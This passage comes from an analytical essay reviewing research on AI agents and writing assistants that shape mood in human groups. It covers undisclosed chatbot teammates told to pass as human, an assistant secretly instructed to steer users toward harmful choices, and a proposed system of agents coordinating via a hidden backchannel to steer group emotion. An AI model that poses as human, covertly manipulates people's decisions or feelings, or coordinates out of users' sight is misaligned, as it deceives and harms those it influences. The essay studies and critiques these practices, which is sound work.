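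Browser extensions also can't be used for experiments that have to change the experiences of entire groups together, as Piccardi and colleagues acknowledge in their guide. This limit matters more for collective mood than the previous one. The participants' friends on X kept their usual feeds, so the experiment can't show whether someone whose feed had made them angrier then wrote angrier posts that affected anyone else.

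## Undisclosed AI teammates in small online groups

An AI agent in a group chat, unlike a browser extension, reaches all the members at once, and they then react to one another as well as to the agent. In 2025, researchers at Monash University and Tsinghua University put such agents into three-person chats without telling the other members.

### Kevin, Stuart and Bob

*Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human–AI Collaboration* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 224 university students recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research. The researchers told the students only that their teammates would be "two other online students". This was true in 30 groups. In another 33 groups, one of the three members was a supportive AI agent, and in another 34, one was a contrarian AI agent.

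Each student first wrote a short plot for a science-fiction film. The group then had ten minutes to invent a plot together in a text chat, where the members appeared under names such as Kevin, Stuart and Bob. Afterwards each student wrote a new plot alone.

Both kinds of agent ran on GPT-5, a language model made by OpenAI, and had the same information about the task. The researchers instructed the supportive agent to praise contributions and build on them, and the contrarian agent to question ideas and propose alternatives. Both had orders to write slightly imperfectly and never to hint that they were machines. A scheduler checked the chat about every 25 seconds and gave the agent a 50 per cent chance of posting, which works out at

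(600 / 25) × 0.5 = 12 messages

in ten minutes, minus any that a limit of three in a row prevented. The chats averaged about 30 messages, so an agent may have written as much as two-fifths of the conversation.

A second experiment applied the same design to a moral dilemma. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2026), 217 students discussed whether a driverless car should sacrifice its passenger to save ten pedestrians, protect the passenger, or choose at random. Of the 93 groups, 31 were all human, 29 had a supportive agent and 33 had a contrarian one.

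The largest of these studies is *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025). Its 905 adult participants did the film task, the car dilemma or a third task, in which they ranked items by their usefulness for survival after a winter plane crash. Some participants worked with two AI teammates and no other humans.

These three experiments are probably not independent. The papers report the same pilot results, and the human-only groups contain 90 people for the film task and 93 for the car dilemma in both the large study and the smaller ones. However, only 61 of the 905 adults gave their occupation as student, which seems inconsistent with two of the papers being about university students. Treating the three as a single body of evidence is still safer.

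All participants consented to a study of online collaboration, and the researchers told them about the AI agents in a debriefing at the end. The large study received no complaints. Like Barsade's students, the participants had agreed to a group exercise but not to undisclosed attempts to influence it.

### Safety, satisfaction and reasoning

None of the papers measured mood. The closest measures were self-reports of psychological safety (the sense that you can take a risk, admit a mistake or ask for help without teammates holding it against you) and of satisfaction with the teamwork. The satisfaction questionnaire included a statement about enjoying the work, but also others about learning and the quality of the results.

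| Outcome | Supportive AI against human-only | Contrarian AI against human-only |
|---|---|---|
| Felt mood | No measurement | No measurement |
| Tone of the AI's messages (905 people) | More positive than humans' | Less positive than humans' |
| Tone of the humans' messages | No comparison | No comparison |
| Psychological safety (224 people) | No detectable difference | Lower (p < 0.001) |
| Satisfaction (224 people) | No detectable difference | Lower (p = 0.006) |
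| Claims with reasons or qualifications (217 people) | 86% against 76% | 77% against 76% |
| Improvement in film plots (224 people) | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |

Jin and colleagues report effect sizes in the film experiment as Cliff's delta, the chance that a random person from one condition scores higher than a random person from another, minus the chance of the reverse. For psychological safety, the delta between human-only and contrarian groups was 0.41. A student from a human-only group would report feeling safer than one from a contrarian group about 70 times in 100, counting ties as half. For satisfaction, the delta was 0.29, or about 65 times in 100.

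Supportive agents made no detectable difference to either, perhaps partly because people were already content. In the large study, the average rating for every statement about satisfaction was above 4 out of 5, which left little room for improvement. The film experiment, unlike Barsade's, included ordinary groups for comparison, which showed that the disagreeable teammate made the difference.

Yan and colleagues also found in that study that one contrarian agent reduced psychological safety by 0.67 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.33 to 1.01) and two reduced it by 0.88. The degrees of freedom (64 and 51) suggest that these estimates compare groups within a single task, probably the film one. If so, they may largely repeat the smaller paper's result. Satisfaction fell by 0.41 standard deviations with one contrarian agent, but this was not statistically significant after the researchers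 corrected for multiple comparisons.

These results don't show that a bad mood spread through the groups. The questionnaires asked about "this team", which included the agent. A student could have found Kevin exhausting but got on well with Bob. The contrarian and supportive agents also argued different things, whereas Barsade's actor gave the same speech in every mood. People whose ideas keep meeting objections may become reluctant to offer more, however kindly the objections are phrased.

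In the large study, Yan and colleagues partly tested whether tone was responsible by scoring the messages with LIWC, the word-counting program from the Facebook experiment. LIWC is better suited to this task because the researchers needed to measure only how the agents wrote. Supportive agents used more positive language than humans did, while contrarian agents used less positive language and more words for negative emotions. These differences accounted for hardly any of the drop in psychological safety, an estimated 0.09 standard deviations with a confidence interval that included zero. The agents' persistent disagreement or something about their timing could explain the rest.

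Tone mattered more for the quality of the discussion. Two raters, who did not know which groups contained an AI, read the chats and scored groups with one supportive agent 0.59 standard deviations above human-only groups, and groups with one contrarian agent 0.86 below. Part of this difference was statistically linked to how many positive-emotion words the agents used. But the chats included the agents' own messages, so the scores may reflect what the agents wrote as much as what the people wrote.

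For the same reason, the experiments provide little evidence about how the humans treated each other. In the film experiment, 38 per cent of groups with a contrarian agent went from an idea to an objection and then to a proposal combining several ideas, compared with 13 per cent of human-only groups. But the researchers coded the humans' and agents' messages together, and the agents made most of the objections. The researchers did not compare how the two humans in a mixed group spoke to each other with how people spoke in human-only groups.

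The agents' effects on reasoning differed from their effects on comfort. In the car experiment, Jin and colleagues found that people in groups with a supportive agent backed up or qualified more of their claims, though the plausible range for the increase was 1 to 18 percentage points and the score may have included the agent's own claims. About a fifth of the students changed their minds about the car, and neither kind of agent detectably affected that share. In the large study's survival task, people who had worked with one contrarian agent improved their rankings by 0.85 standard deviations more than people in human-only groups, so a teammate who makes people uncomfortable can apparently still help them find a better answer.

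### The experiment that is still missing

Researchers could directly test contagion from an AI agent by having it make the same points cheerfully in some groups and gloomily in others, and asking the humans about their mood before and after. No one seems to have published such an experiment yet. *How Human is AI?* (2026) tested influence in the opposite direction. Its participants expressed anger, blame or praise to ChatGPT and then wrote emails to a person, which the researchers examined. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) studied emotions spreading through a simulated crowd, but the crowd consisted entirely of AI agents.

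In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025) took physiological measurements from people working in teams on a virtual-reality task. When a human-like AI teammate joined, people communicated less, their arousal rose, and the teams performed worse than human-only ones. Arousal, or how activated the body is, rises with both stress and excitement, so the increase doesn't show whether people felt worse. The study compared teams with and without an AI teammate, and did not vary whether the AI was cheerful or gloomy.

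### Who could tell that a teammate was an AI

After the chats, participants marked each teammate as human, AI or "not sure". In the film experiment, they correctly marked 25.5 per cent of supportive agents and 31.6 per cent of contrarian ones as AI. In the car experiment, the figures were 28.8 and 23.7 per cent respectively. These percentages alone don't show how well participants could tell AI from humans, because people also mistake humans for machines.

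Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, report both kinds of answer for 786 people who seem to come from the large experiment. Participants labelled 217 of 685 AI teammates as AI (31.7 per cent), and also 245 of 887 humans (27.6 per cent). When someone called a teammate an AI, the chance of being right was

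217 / (217 + 245) = 47 per cent.

Picking a teammate at random would have turned up an AI 44 per cent of the time. Suspicion was therefore almost worthless as evidence.

People who knew more about AI did no better, and neither age nor education made a detectable difference. (In *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (2026), participants aged 35 or over were better at spotting social media bots than younger ones, but there were only 25 of them.)

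Participants often mentioned quick replies, repetition and a scripted manner as signs of a machine. They were less suspicious of teammates who replied slowly or wrote in a conversational style. But in groups of two humans and one AI, reply speed did not distinguish the agents from the humans. The researchers had designed the agents to seem human, and a conversational style was more typical of the agents than of the humans.

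The messages did contain better clues. A statistical model picked out the AI in 95.3 per cent of these groups, compared with a third expected from guessing. The agents used fewer function words, such as "the" and "of", a more varied vocabulary and a more positive tone. But Yan and colleagues had trained the model on chats in which they already knew which members were AI, an advantage nobody has in a real chat. Participants rated the agents as slightly less human than the people, at 5.10 against 5.40 on a seven-point scale, so they may have sensed a slight difference without being able to identify the AI.

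Participants noticed how the agents behaved, rating contrarian agents 4.25 out of 7 for conflict on average and supportive ones 2.51. The students in Barsade's study had also noticed the actor's mood. Participants in the AI experiments were not asked whether they thought a teammate was trying to influence them, or whether they had noticed any change in their own mood.

Asking people whether Kevin was an AI suggests the idea to them, so their answers don't show how many had wondered about it during the chat.

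Spotting an AI in ten minutes of text with strangers is hard, but people can do better with more time or information. *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026) describes a game in which middle-school pupils voted on which player was an AI. The odds of a correct vote rose by about 21 per cent with each round and were about 51 per cent higher on the second day. Some pupils used information that the AI could not have. In the video calls of *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026), some people recognised an undisclosed AI within ten seconds from its face or its delays, and another noticed that it kept repeating their phrases. Others never realised they were talking to an AI. In the warehouse chat, Tom has months to find out that Robin is not a man at the other site, and he could ask someone who works there.

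### Whether suspicion protected anyone

The papers on the film and car experiments do not report whether students who identified the agent reacted to it differently. In the large study, Yan and colleagues scored each person on how accurately they told humans from AIs, and adjusting for this score did not change the main results. The effects on psychological safety and satisfaction seemed to vary in size with accuracy, but people at every level of accuracy reported more of both with supportive agents than with contrarian ones.

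This does not settle whether suspicion helps, because the score measured accuracy. A person who suspected everyone would have scored about zero, the same as a person who suspected nobody. The experiment also cannot show whether disclosure alone is enough to prevent this kind of influence, because the researchers did not tell any group about the AI before the chat. The paper concludes that it is not enough, which may be true.

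### Groups that knew about the AI

An AI can influence a group even when the group knows it is an AI and does not regard it as a member. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024), 77 per cent of participants disagreed that the AI assistant was part of their team, and 93 per cent disagreed that it was a leader. The assistant still affected what the teams paid attention to and which words they used.

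Other groups give an AI some standing. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) describes group chats with personalised agents, including one called Liv. When somebody summoned Meta AI, the platform's standard assistant, another member told it "you're excused, please leave", while Liv remained welcome. The evidence is a handful of anecdotes, but it suggests that a name and a familiar personality can lead a group to accept an agent when it would not accept a generic assistant.

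An agent's rank at work can be unclear. One employee interviewed for *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) compared the team's agent to an intern taking instructions from nine people. Another wanted it to nudge colleagues to finish their tasks, which is closer to a manager's job. Robin's rank is similarly unclear in the warehouse chat, where it jokes like a coworker but works for the manager.

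The most detailed study of a disclosed agent is *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (Johnson, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Eighteen pairs of friends, colleagues or partners held video discussions with Lisa, a talking AI agent with a cartoon face. The participants knew Lisa was an AI, but not that the researchers had given it a position to argue for. When the pairs planned a school on Mars, for instance, Lisa argued that it should have space for culture and the arts.

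Each pair tried three arrangements. In one, Lisa sat at the virtual table and could speak at any time. In another, it waited at the edge until someone invited it in. In the third, it stayed in private rooms where each person could consult it alone. With Lisa at the table, people disagreed with it openly, but more politely than they would have in private. One explained that "you're afraid of the judgment of other humans". They also looked out for each other. One participant, whose side Lisa kept taking, worried that their partner would feel crowded out and began supporting the partner's ideas.

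Participants were more competitive in the private rooms. Both members of one pair asked Lisa for help against the other, and one requested an argument that would "just destroy their reasoning". Participants were also less critical of what they heard there, because Lisa tended to agree with them before adding its own agenda. When one participant suggested that students could bond by cooking together, Lisa praised the idea and proposed that they trace each ingredient around the world, which suited the global theme it was promoting. Another pair had settled on cultural experiences, but came back from their private rooms talking about trade routes.

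Johnson and colleagues did not measure mood, and 18 pairs are too few for firm conclusions about which arrangement gives an agent the most influence. The pairs' own ratings of how much Lisa had affected their decisions did not differ detectably between arrangements. But the study shows that people can know they are talking to a machine and still miss what it is trying to do. Ines is in the same position with Robin, which is also most effective when it agrees with people.

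### Recognising manipulation

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, studied this problem in one-to-one conversations. Their 233 participants discussed imaginary financial or emotional problems with an AI assistant, and rated four possible responses to the problem before and after the conversation. Some participants had a neutral assistant. Others had one secretly instructed to steer them towards a harmful option, such as blaming themselves for a conflict. For a third group, the manipulative assistant also had a list of psychological tactics.

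In the emotional scenarios, participants switched to a harmful option in 42.3 per cent of cases with the basic manipulative assistant and in 12.8 per cent with the neutral one. The list of tactics made no difference (41.5 per cent). Few people seemed to realise what was happening:

| Assistant | Mentioned signs of influence, emotional scenarios (%) | Mentioned signs of influence, financial scenarios (%) |
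|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.5 | 0 |
| Manipulative | 8.1 | 13.2 |
| Manipulative, with tactics | 9.7 | 28.9 |

For the emotional scenarios, these differences are not statistically significant. The researchers did not ask about hidden motives, so the figures include only people who raised the subject themselves and may miss others who had doubts. Still, 86 per cent of those with the basic manipulative assistant in the emotional scenarios found it helpful, almost the same as for the neutral one. The assistant with tactics relied most on making people feel good, particularly in the emotional scenarios, and people may be slower to suspect a sympathetic listener than a sales pitch.

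*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 participants in which labelling a chatbot as an AI made no meaningful difference to how persuasive it was, but disclosing that it was trying to persuade people made it less persuasive. This favours telling people Robin's purpose over only labelling it as an AI. However, the experiment tested persuasion, and moods may respond differently. People can discount an argument once they know why someone is making it, but Robin's joke might be just as funny to a reader who knew its purpose.

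## AI writing suggestions that change the tone between people

An AI can change the mood of a group it doesn't belong to by suggesting or rewriting what the members send each other. Robin posts under its own name, so anyone in the warehouse chat who grew suspicious could ask who Robin is. If an AI had instead helped Dana word her complaint, her coworkers would have had nobody to ask about. They would have seen a milder message from Dana and concluded that she was only mildly annoyed.

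Researchers call this AI-mediated communication. Jeffrey Hancock, who worked on both the Facebook and the X experiments, defined it with two colleagues in 2020. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) quotes their definition, in which a program acts for a communicator "by modifying, augmenting, or generating messages". This covers both one-tap replies in a messaging app and a condolence letter written entirely by ChatGPT.

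### Suggested replies

*Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023) provided some of the first experimental evidence on how AI writing suggestions affect the tone between people. The researchers paired up 438 people who do small online jobs through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and asked each pair to agree by text on how the site should handle unfairly rejected work. They decided at random, separately for each person, who could use replies suggested by Google's software. Participants didn't know whether their partner had the suggestions.

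Suggested replies made up 14.3 per cent of messages. When people's partners used more of them, people rated those partners as more cooperative and felt closer to them. They also wrote more positively themselves, even in the messages they typed without help. The researchers measured this with VADER, a program that scores the tone of text from −1 to 1. They estimated that a partner who switched from typing everything to sending only suggested replies would raise the tone of the other person's typed messages by 0.208. At the average rate of use, that comes to

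0.208 × 0.143 ≈ 0.03,

a very small shift on a scale two points long. The effect on ratings of cooperation is too imprecise to call large or small, since the top of its plausible range is about ten times the bottom.

The second experiment casts doubt on whether the tone spread to people's own words. Another 291 pairs received either Google's suggestions, only positive suggestions ("I like it"), only negative suggestions ("No you are not"), or no suggestions. Conversations with negative suggestions were more negative than those with positive suggestions (d = 0.35) or Google's (d = 0.32). But when the researchers scored only what people had typed, the groups hardly differed. Conversations with Google's suggestions were also not detectably more positive than those with no suggestions.

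After the first experiment, the researchers explained what suggested replies were and asked people how often they thought their partner had used them. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.22 with actual use. The more people suspected their partner of using suggested replies, the less cooperative and more domineering they found that partner, regardless of actual use. Yet people liked partners who really did use the AI. The dislike may have come before the suspicion, because someone who found a partner cold might have decided that the partner was using canned replies.

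### Advice to sound friendlier or tougher

Some assistants comment on tone and leave the rewriting to the sender. In *AI-based writing assistants for emotional tone* (Hagedorn, Klinger and Sassenberg, 2026), participants imagined haggling with a shop over a bicycle repair and wrote the shop a one-sentence message. An AI judged the tone of the message and recommended the opposite, either friendly to make a good impression or assertive to get a better offer. A comparison group got one of these recommendations at random.

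In two experiments with 763 and 769 people, 57 and 58 per cent of those who received the AI's advice chose to change their message, compared with 36 and 40 per cent in the comparison groups. They were at least as willing to sound tougher as to sound friendlier. Another 408 people, who did not know that anyone had received advice, then read the messages from the shop's side. The table shows their average ratings, on scales from 1 to 9, of messages that senders revised after the AI's advice.

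| Advice to the sender | What recipients rated | Original | Revised | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound friendly | Positive tone | 3.82 | 4.66 | 0.44 |
| Sound friendly | Would enjoy working with this customer | 3.77 | 4.62 | 0.36 |
| Sound assertive | Negative tone | 3.73 | 4.17 | 0.31 |
| Sound assertive | Willing to make concessions | 5.20 | 4.71 | −0.20 |

The advice to sound friendly worked. The advice to sound assertive changed the tone but made recipients less willing to concede, the opposite of its purpose. Both findings are based on what recipients perceived in the message and what they said they would do. Recipients were not asked whether a tougher message had irritated them, and it may not have, since they had no real repair to negotiate.

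### What writers let through

Unlike the bicycle negotiators, who reworded their own sentences, people who let an AI write for them often leave its text unchanged. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political questions. An AI model then wrote a version for them, which they could edit until it reflected their opinion. They edited only 23 per cent of these versions, and preferred the AI's paragraph to their own 63 per cent of the time.

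The researchers showed both kinds of paragraph to 10,017 readers without mentioning AI. On 100-point scales, readers rated the same writers 4.5 points friendlier, 9.1 points more hopeful and 3.7 points less angry when the AI had helped. The writers' feelings about the issue presumably had not changed between paragraphs.

Writers generally disliked the idea of AI distorting the emotions they seemed to express. But in a follow-up with 669 people, warnings about the AI's distortions had no detectable effect on how often they edited or preferred its text. These warnings were general, and a writer might react differently if she saw that readers found her own paragraph less angry than she was.

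Suggestions can also affect the person who accepts them. In two experiments with 2,582 participants, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) gave biased suggestions to people writing about social issues (*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*). The writers' stated attitudes moved towards the AI's position, and most were unaware of the bias. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, calls this "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The experiments tested opinions, so they don't show whether someone who sends a softened complaint also ends up less annoyed.

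### A whole chat with an assistant

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2025) comes closest to testing a group's mood. In the study, 711 Americans discussed divisive political topics in chats of three or four people over four three-minute rounds, and could move to another chat between rounds. In 20 of the 80 sessions, GPT-4o offered everyone messages that acknowledged the other members' views and looked for common ground.

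People sent these suggestions as 37 per cent of their messages, nearly always without changing a word. On the VADER scale, their messages were 0.136 more positive than those in sessions without AI. A quarter of the participants never used a suggestion, but the messages people typed themselves were also more positive, by 0.047. Typed messages made up 63 per cent of the total, so they contributed roughly

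0.63 × 0.047 ≈ 0.03,

or a little over a fifth of the rise. That could be tone spreading from person to person. But everyone had the suggestions on their screen and could have borrowed from them. In other sessions, a standing instruction to be cooperative raised positivity by 0.036 without any AI suggestions, so a reminder to be nice may explain much of it.

The friendlier tone seems to have helped, because people with different opinions became more likely to share a chat. Less obviously, the assistant also removed most of the clue that tone usually gives members about how much they disagree. In sessions without AI, people wrote less positively the further their opinions were from those of the others in the chat. With the AI's help, this pattern almost disappeared.

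### From scolding a chatbot to writing to a colleague

A chatbot might also affect the tone between people without writing any of their messages, if how they treat it carries over to how they treat each other. In *How Human is AI?*, Bernays, Pereira and Menges asked American supervisors to improve a company's public statement with ChatGPT and get its advice on an ethical dilemma. The researchers assigned each supervisor to praise ChatGPT, blame it, express anger at it or stay neutral. Each supervisor then wrote an email, without AI, to an imaginary subordinate who had forgotten a critical product test. Two raters who did not know which group each supervisor had been in scored 151 of these emails from 1 to 5.

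| What raters saw in the email | After blaming ChatGPT | After praising ChatGPT | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion | 2.21 | 1.38 | 0.70 |
| Hostility | 2.08 | 1.21 | 0.82 |
| Disappointment | 2.78 | 1.61 | 0.79 |

These differences are large, but the paper reports no difference between either group and the people who stayed neutral. Blaming ChatGPT may have made the emails harsher, or praising it may have made them gentler. The paper also reports no carry-over from showing anger, which is odd if bad temper persists. The supervisors had just practised telling someone to feel ashamed of poor work, and Jamie's mistake gave them an obvious chance to do it again. They could have done so in a good mood, but the researchers did not measure mood.

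Few people are rude to a chatbot unless instructed to be. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations and classified users as rude in 0.9 per cent and as blunt, meaning that they gave terse commands, in 81.5 per cent. If everyday use of chatbots makes people less polite, bluntness is a more likely cause than rudeness, but Bernays and colleagues did not test its effects.

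### What recipients assume

Recipients rarely suspect that an AI has helped. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, showed 647 people emails and asked what they thought of the senders. People who knew that an AI had generated the email judged the sender much more harshly than people who believed the sender had written it. Those who were not told how the email was written judged the sender just as favourably as those who believed the sender had written it, although 46 per cent of the sample had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks. Molnar reports in The Conversation that frequent users of AI were no more suspicious than others.

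This is stranger given a study described in *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (Setionago, 2026), where people expected others to use such tools more than they would themselves. Apparently people can believe that everyone uses these tools and still not consider that a kind message they receive may have been written with one.

Telling recipients that AI helped write a message can make the sender seem less warm. Khadpe and colleagues had 280 people read a message from an imaginary friend, John, with or without a note that AI had helped write parts of it. On a seven-point scale of warmth, the note lowered John's rating from 5.59 to 4.76 when he was thanking them and from 5.83 to 4.75 when he was apologising. It made no detectable difference when he was bragging or blaming them. The researchers conclude that a label makes any message weaker evidence of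 the sender's character. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and Matulic, 2025), a study with 261 participants, likewise found that disclosure harmed readers' perceptions most in social and interpersonal writing.

### Ten people, six assistants

In a hypothetical team of ten, six people use an assistant that softens their messages. Everyone posts ten messages a day. If the six send the assistant's wording as often as Huq's participants did, about 22 of the day's 100 messages are softened. Each of the other four people reads 90 messages from colleagues, about a quarter of them softened. Each of the six also reads about 19 softened messages from the other five users.

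Priya, one of the six, types to Marcus: "You've missed the deadline again and I had to cover for you." The assistant suggests "Thanks for all your work on this! Could we look at the deadline together?" She is busy, so she sends it. Marcus, who doesn't use the assistant, concludes that she isn't bothered and replies with a joke. Elena reads the exchange and thinks the two are getting on well. The tone of the conversation has improved, and Marcus and Elena may really feel better, but Priya is as angry as before.

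Priya saw both versions of her message and accepted the change. If she turned on the softening herself, she also knew its purpose, but if her employer turned it on for everyone, she may think of the assistant as a grammar checker. Either way, she agreed only to changes to her own messages and had no say over the softened ones she gets from the other five. Marcus and Elena agreed to nothing, and they can't avoid the influence by declining to use the assistant.

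Suppose every message written with AI help has a label, whether or not the law requires one. Marcus learns from the label that an AI assistant helped with Priya's message. He still can't tell whether the assistant corrected a comma or removed her anger, whether she or their employer chose the softening, or whether the wording caused his relief. His own joke has no label because he typed it himself, although the assistant's wording prompted it. If Khadpe's results carry over to real colleagues, he will also give Priya less credit for her thanks, even when she means it.

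Telling the whole team that the assistant tones down criticism would give Marcus more of the information he needs. Together with the label, it would give him a reason to ask Priya how annoyed she really is. Showing him her first draft would answer that question directly, but it would also undo the softening, and Priya may have been glad she didn't have to send that draft.

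## A design for AI agents that steer group mood in real time

The assistants in Priya's team worked separately, each softening one person's messages. *Generative Intelligence Systems in the Flow of Group Emotions* (Koch, Nahulan and colleagues, 2025) proposes AI agents that work together. They would share readings of people's moods, work out the group's mood and coordinate their messages to change it during the conversation. The four authors developed the design while working at IBM, which has applied for a patent on it.

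Koch and colleagues have benign aims. They want agents to calm hostility before it spreads and to support people in distress. One sarcastic remark can sour a whole discussion, and a chatbot that deals with a single user cannot detect this.

### From a complaint to a coordinated reply

The system would work in five steps.

1. Each agent analyses its user's messages. Software scores how pleasant each message is, looks for emotions such as joy, anger or sadness, and follows them over the course of the conversation.
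2. The agents pool their readings. A shared component puts conversations with similar moods together, using clustering, a method that sorts items by similarity without preset categories.
3. The same component finds the prevailing mood from how often each mood occurs, how strong it is and how long it lasts.
4. Another component selects a coordinated response with decision trees, which are chains of if-then rules. A generative model then writes each agent's messages in a suitable tone, for example with encouragement, sympathy or a little humour.
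5. The system checks how people's moods change and adjusts the agents' wording and timing. It does this by reinforcement learning, which makes a choice more likely after it has scored well.

Suppose Robin ran on this system. Dana's message about the rota would score as angry, and the shared component would compare it with her coworkers' messages. If most of those were cheerful, Dana's mood would differ from the group's. Koch and colleagues write that agents can target "emotionally divergent users" with responses that bring them closer to the group, so Robin would thank her and make a joke. When she answered "ha, fine", the system would record an improvement, and a quick joke would become more likely the next time somebody complained.

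That record would be wrong if Dana was still furious. Even a language model that judges tone well can't detect a feeling someone chooses to hide, so a system rewarded for more pleasant messages could learn to make complaining feel rude or pointless.

The agents could also count their own messages when measuring the group's mood. If people post ten emotional messages, four of them positive, and the agents add ten positive ones, the positive share rises from 40 to 70 per cent even if nobody's mood has changed. Koch and colleagues don't describe a step that excludes the agents' messages from the measurement.

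It is also unclear which mood the agents should aim for. One question in the paper is how to promote "positive affective convergence", but making a group's moods more alike doesn't always make them more pleasant. If five of the seven coworkers were angry about the rota, making the other two feel the same way would spread the anger, while cheering everyone up would mean working against the majority's mood. Someone has to choose between these aims, and in the warehouse that would be the manager.

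### Who would see the agents

Koch and colleagues describe several ways to arrange people and agents. None includes a notice to users, so the last column of the table lists what people would probably miss.

| Arrangement | What people see | What stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| One person talks to one agent | The agent's replies | Readings of their mood go to other agents, and other users' moods influence the replies |
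| Each person has a private assistant outside the shared chat | Their own assistant's advice | Other people's assistants, and what the assistants exchange |
| Agents watch a shared chat and sometimes post | Occasional calming or cheering messages | The monitoring between posts |
| Agents take part as members | Messages from each agent | The group readings behind the messages |
| Agents take part and confer among themselves | Messages from several agents | The joint plan |

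Private assistants that confer in the background would be especially hard to notice, because no AI posts in the shared chat. After Dana complained, Tom's assistant might suggest that he thank her for covering on Saturday, while hers advised her to sleep on it. Tom's thanks would carry no AI label, and he may well mean them. He would have agreed to use an assistant, but probably not to let it act on a reading of Dana's mood, and Dana would not have agreed to anything Tom's assistant did.

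In the last arrangement, the agents coordinate through what Koch and colleagues call a "hidden backchannel". "Hidden" may mean only that it is a technical channel users have no reason to look at, but the effect on a group is the same either way. If three agents in a chat laugh off a complaint, the other members take this as three separate judgements that it wasn't serious, even though the agents are all posting the same shared judgement. Even people who knew that all three were AI agents might not realise that they were acting on a shared plan.

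### What the paper and the patent application establish

The paper by Koch and colleagues describes the architecture, the arrangements and three imagined uses, but it contains no experiment or data. Yet they say in the abstract that they present experimental results that illustrate how well the system senses and steers group mood. They conclude that the framework "proves effective" in several arrangements and has its strongest impact when agents can both talk to people and coordinate.

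Some of the background is also poorly supported. After describing Barsade's experiment with salary committees, Koch and colleagues say that negative emotions often spread more strongly and quickly than positive ones. Barsade had predicted this, but her experiment did not find it.

The paper has no procedure for consent either. Koch and colleagues hope for "ethically responsible" interactions, but they don't explain how a company would tell people about the system, ask whether it may share their moods with other agents, or let them refuse. How much this matters depends on the use. In one imagined case, a patient becomes anxious during an online consultation. An assistant offers support and coping strategies, and may suggest meeting patients with similar feelings. Many patients would welcome that, and a clinic could easily ask for their consent when they register.

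Another user is being bullied online. The system would put this person in touch with sympathetic peers and control how visible distressing posts are. Its purpose is protective, but Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that hiding hostile posts could worsen people's anxiety and depression, so the system would still need a trial. The remaining user is a customer frustrated that a product is out of stock. An agent comforts the customer and suggests alternatives, and Koch and colleagues list better customer retention and trust in the brand among the results. Because the company has an interest in the customer's mood, its failure to disclose the purpose is harder to defend.

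IBM's patent application, US20250094842A1, dates from 19 September 2023 and became public in March 2025. The paper's acknowledgement calls it a patent, but its reference list describes it as "pending approval" in July 2025. Patent Leaderboard's *Fernando Luiz Koch*, a list of patents granted to the lead author, shows none on emotional contagion. Its newest entry is from August 2025, so the patent office could have granted or rejected the application since then. A patent would let IBM stop others from using the invention, but it would not show that the invention works or that anyone has built it.

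Companies are already trying out the sensing part by itself. IBM Think's *The workplace learns to feel* reports that they are testing AI that flags stress, frustration and disengagement at work. Critics quoted there warn that such systems could cross lines or misfire in matters such as hiring and health. (Whether European Union law would allow the full design is a separate question.)

### A chat channel made of equations

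The idea that software could shift a chat's mood is older than today's language models. Tadić and Šuvakov (2013), in *Can Human-Like Bots Control Collective Mood*, simulated a channel where people discuss Ubuntu, a free operating system. They took the timing of new arrivals and the users' habits from records of the real channel. Each simulated user had a valence between −1 and 1 and a level of arousal, and posted messages that carried its current emotion. Users with higher arousal were more likely to post.

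The researchers then added a bot that was always present and posted to the whole channel, on average about every ten simulated minutes. One version always expressed joy and another always expressed misery. The rule for a user's valence in the next minute is

v(next) = (1 − γ)·v + [(h + q·H) / (1 + q)] × [1 + c·(v − v³)] × [1 − |v|]

The first term is what remains of the present mood v after a fraction γ has faded. The rest is a push from recent messages, where h is the tone of messages addressed to this user, H is the tone of the whole channel, and q sets how much the channel counts. The last bracket weakens the push when the user's mood is already extreme, and the bracket with c adjusts it further. Tadić and Šuvakov set γ at 0.1 and c at 0.5. The push applies only in minutes when the user is due to act, and in all other minutes the mood just fades.

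The tone of the channel depends on the shares of positive and negative messages among the emotional ones, P and N, and on the sign r of the user's own mood:

H = [(1 − 0.4r)·P − (1 + 0.4r)·N] / 1.4

A cheerful user has r = 1, so bad messages count for more and good ones for less. For a gloomy user it is the other way round.

Take a user in a neutral mood (v = 0 and r = 0) who receives no direct messages (h = 0), with q = 0.4 and 85 per cent of the channel's emotional messages positive. In the first minute,

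H = (0.85 − 0.15) / 1.4 = 0.50

v = 0 + (0.4 × 0.50 / 1.4) × 1 × 1 ≈ 0.14

The user is now slightly cheerful, so r = 1. If the user is due to act again in the second minute,

H = (0.6 × 0.85 − 1.4 × 0.15) / 1.4 ≈ 0.21

v = 0.9 × 0.143 + (0.4 × 0.214 / 1.4) × 1.07 × 0.857 ≈ 0.18

The second rise is smaller because the few negative messages now count for more and some of the first rise has faded. With an update every minute, the user's mood would level off at about 0.42. Without further updates, it would halve about every six and a half minutes.

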